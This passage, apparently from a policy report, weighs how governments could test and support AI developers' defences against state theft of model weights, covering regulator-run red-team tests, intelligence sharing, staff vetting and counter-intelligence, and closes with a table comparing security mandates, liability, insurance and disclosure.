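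Testers must also obey the law, so they can't bribe an engineer, threaten relatives who live abroad, or tamper with equipment at a factory, as a foreign service can. The usual solution is to start the test partway through the attack. The regulator could give the team an ordinary employee's access, or control of one supplier's software, on the assumption that a state could have obtained it. This tests whether the remaining defences hold, but not how likely an engineer would be to take a bribe.

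The test must not make the weights easier to steal. The team could try to copy a decoy file of the same size, so that the real weights never leave the building. A spy could still use the team's report to get in, so the developer and the regulator would have to guard it almost as carefully as the weights.

Passing such a test is good evidence that a developer can stop many OC4 operations, but much weaker evidence that it can stop OC5 operations. Failing is more informative, because a state can probably take the weights if a law-abiding team with a known budget can.

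The government would first have to rebuild its capacity. Mitch and colleagues report that its teams already struggle to meet heavy demand and keep staff, and that CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025. Developers may also resist letting officials attack their networks, for fear of exposing trade secrets or attracting more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which the developer's own security staff watch the attack and learn from it. These exercises would be useful practice but a poor basis for fines, since the defenders would know about the attack in advance.

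### Help that only a government can give

A fine can make Acme willing to pay for anything on sale, but some defences against states are not for sale.

Acme can't buy classified intelligence about who plans to steal its model, but the government could tell it how badly a particular state wants the model, which methods that state has used elsewhere, and which internet addresses its hackers are using now. One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much technical detail that companies can find themselves, and too few of the broader assessments that help executives decide how much to spend on security. Those assessments would matter most to a developer that underestimates the risk.

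Officials can share secrets with a developer by giving security clearances to a few of its staff, or by writing summaries that leave out the sources. Cleared staff must read the material in special rooms and may be unable to tell their colleagues why a safeguard is needed. Summaries reach more people but contain less detail. Sharing more information doesn't always help, because a security team that receives hundreds of warnings may overlook the important one.

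Vetting is also limited without official help. A private company can check references and public records, but it can't search intelligence files for an applicant's links to a foreign service. The government could put staff in sensitive jobs through a full security clearance, but only US citizens are eligible, so this would exclude many of the foreign researchers developers depend on. It could instead run narrower checks and tell the developer only whether a person had passed. Chemical plants once sent the government names to compare with a terrorism watchlist, and the programme identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access to the plants. A similar check would miss a spy with a clean record, or an employee who agreed to sell secrets after being hired. It could also flag innocent people, who would need a way to appeal.

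Counter-intelligence, the work of finding and disrupting foreign spies, depends on powers that no company has. The FBI can watch a suspected intelligence officer, get a warrant to read messages, and warn an engineer the officer has approached. Acme may see only that the engineer has a new friend. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government rank threats to AI developers higher among its intelligence collection priorities, which would lead agencies to look for such plots before a developer notices anything.

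Suppose that without this help, Acme's $1 billion would cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to only 6%, instead of 2%. The defences would prevent $4 billion of harm a year instead of $8 billion, so the help would be worth $4 billion a year to society. A fine could not make up that difference, because no amount of private spending would replace the missing powers. A law that punishes developers for failing to stop theft by states should therefore give them access to vetting and intelligence, and could make that access conditional on meeting a minimum level such as SL3.

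### The four rules compared

The table compares the rules when the attacker is a state. It assumes that the mandate includes inspections and tests.

| | Security mandate | Liability | Insurance | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection:** must somebody notice a theft? | No | Yes | Yes, before the insurer pays | Not for published practices, but yes for reports of theft |
| **Proof:** what must somebody show? | A missing safeguard or a failed test | That the stolen model caused harm and, under negligence, that the developer was careless | The same as for liability; an insurer relying on a state-attack exclusion must also show that a state was involved | A false statement, a broken promise or a missing report |
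| **Ability to pay:** do limited assets weaken it? | Little, because fines can be smaller and a regulator can suspend work | Yes: Acme can pay only half of $100 billion | Less, but commercial cover may stop at about $20 billion | Little, except where only a huge fine would make a developer report publicly |
| **Information:** who must judge security? | The regulator, with help from intelligence agencies | A court under negligence; only the developer under strict liability | The insurer, which has few relevant claims to learn from | Readers, most of whom can't check what they read |
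| **Cost:** what is the main expense? | Inspectors, testers and slower research | Rare but long and complex lawsuits | Premiums far above expected claims | Little money, but some help to attackers |
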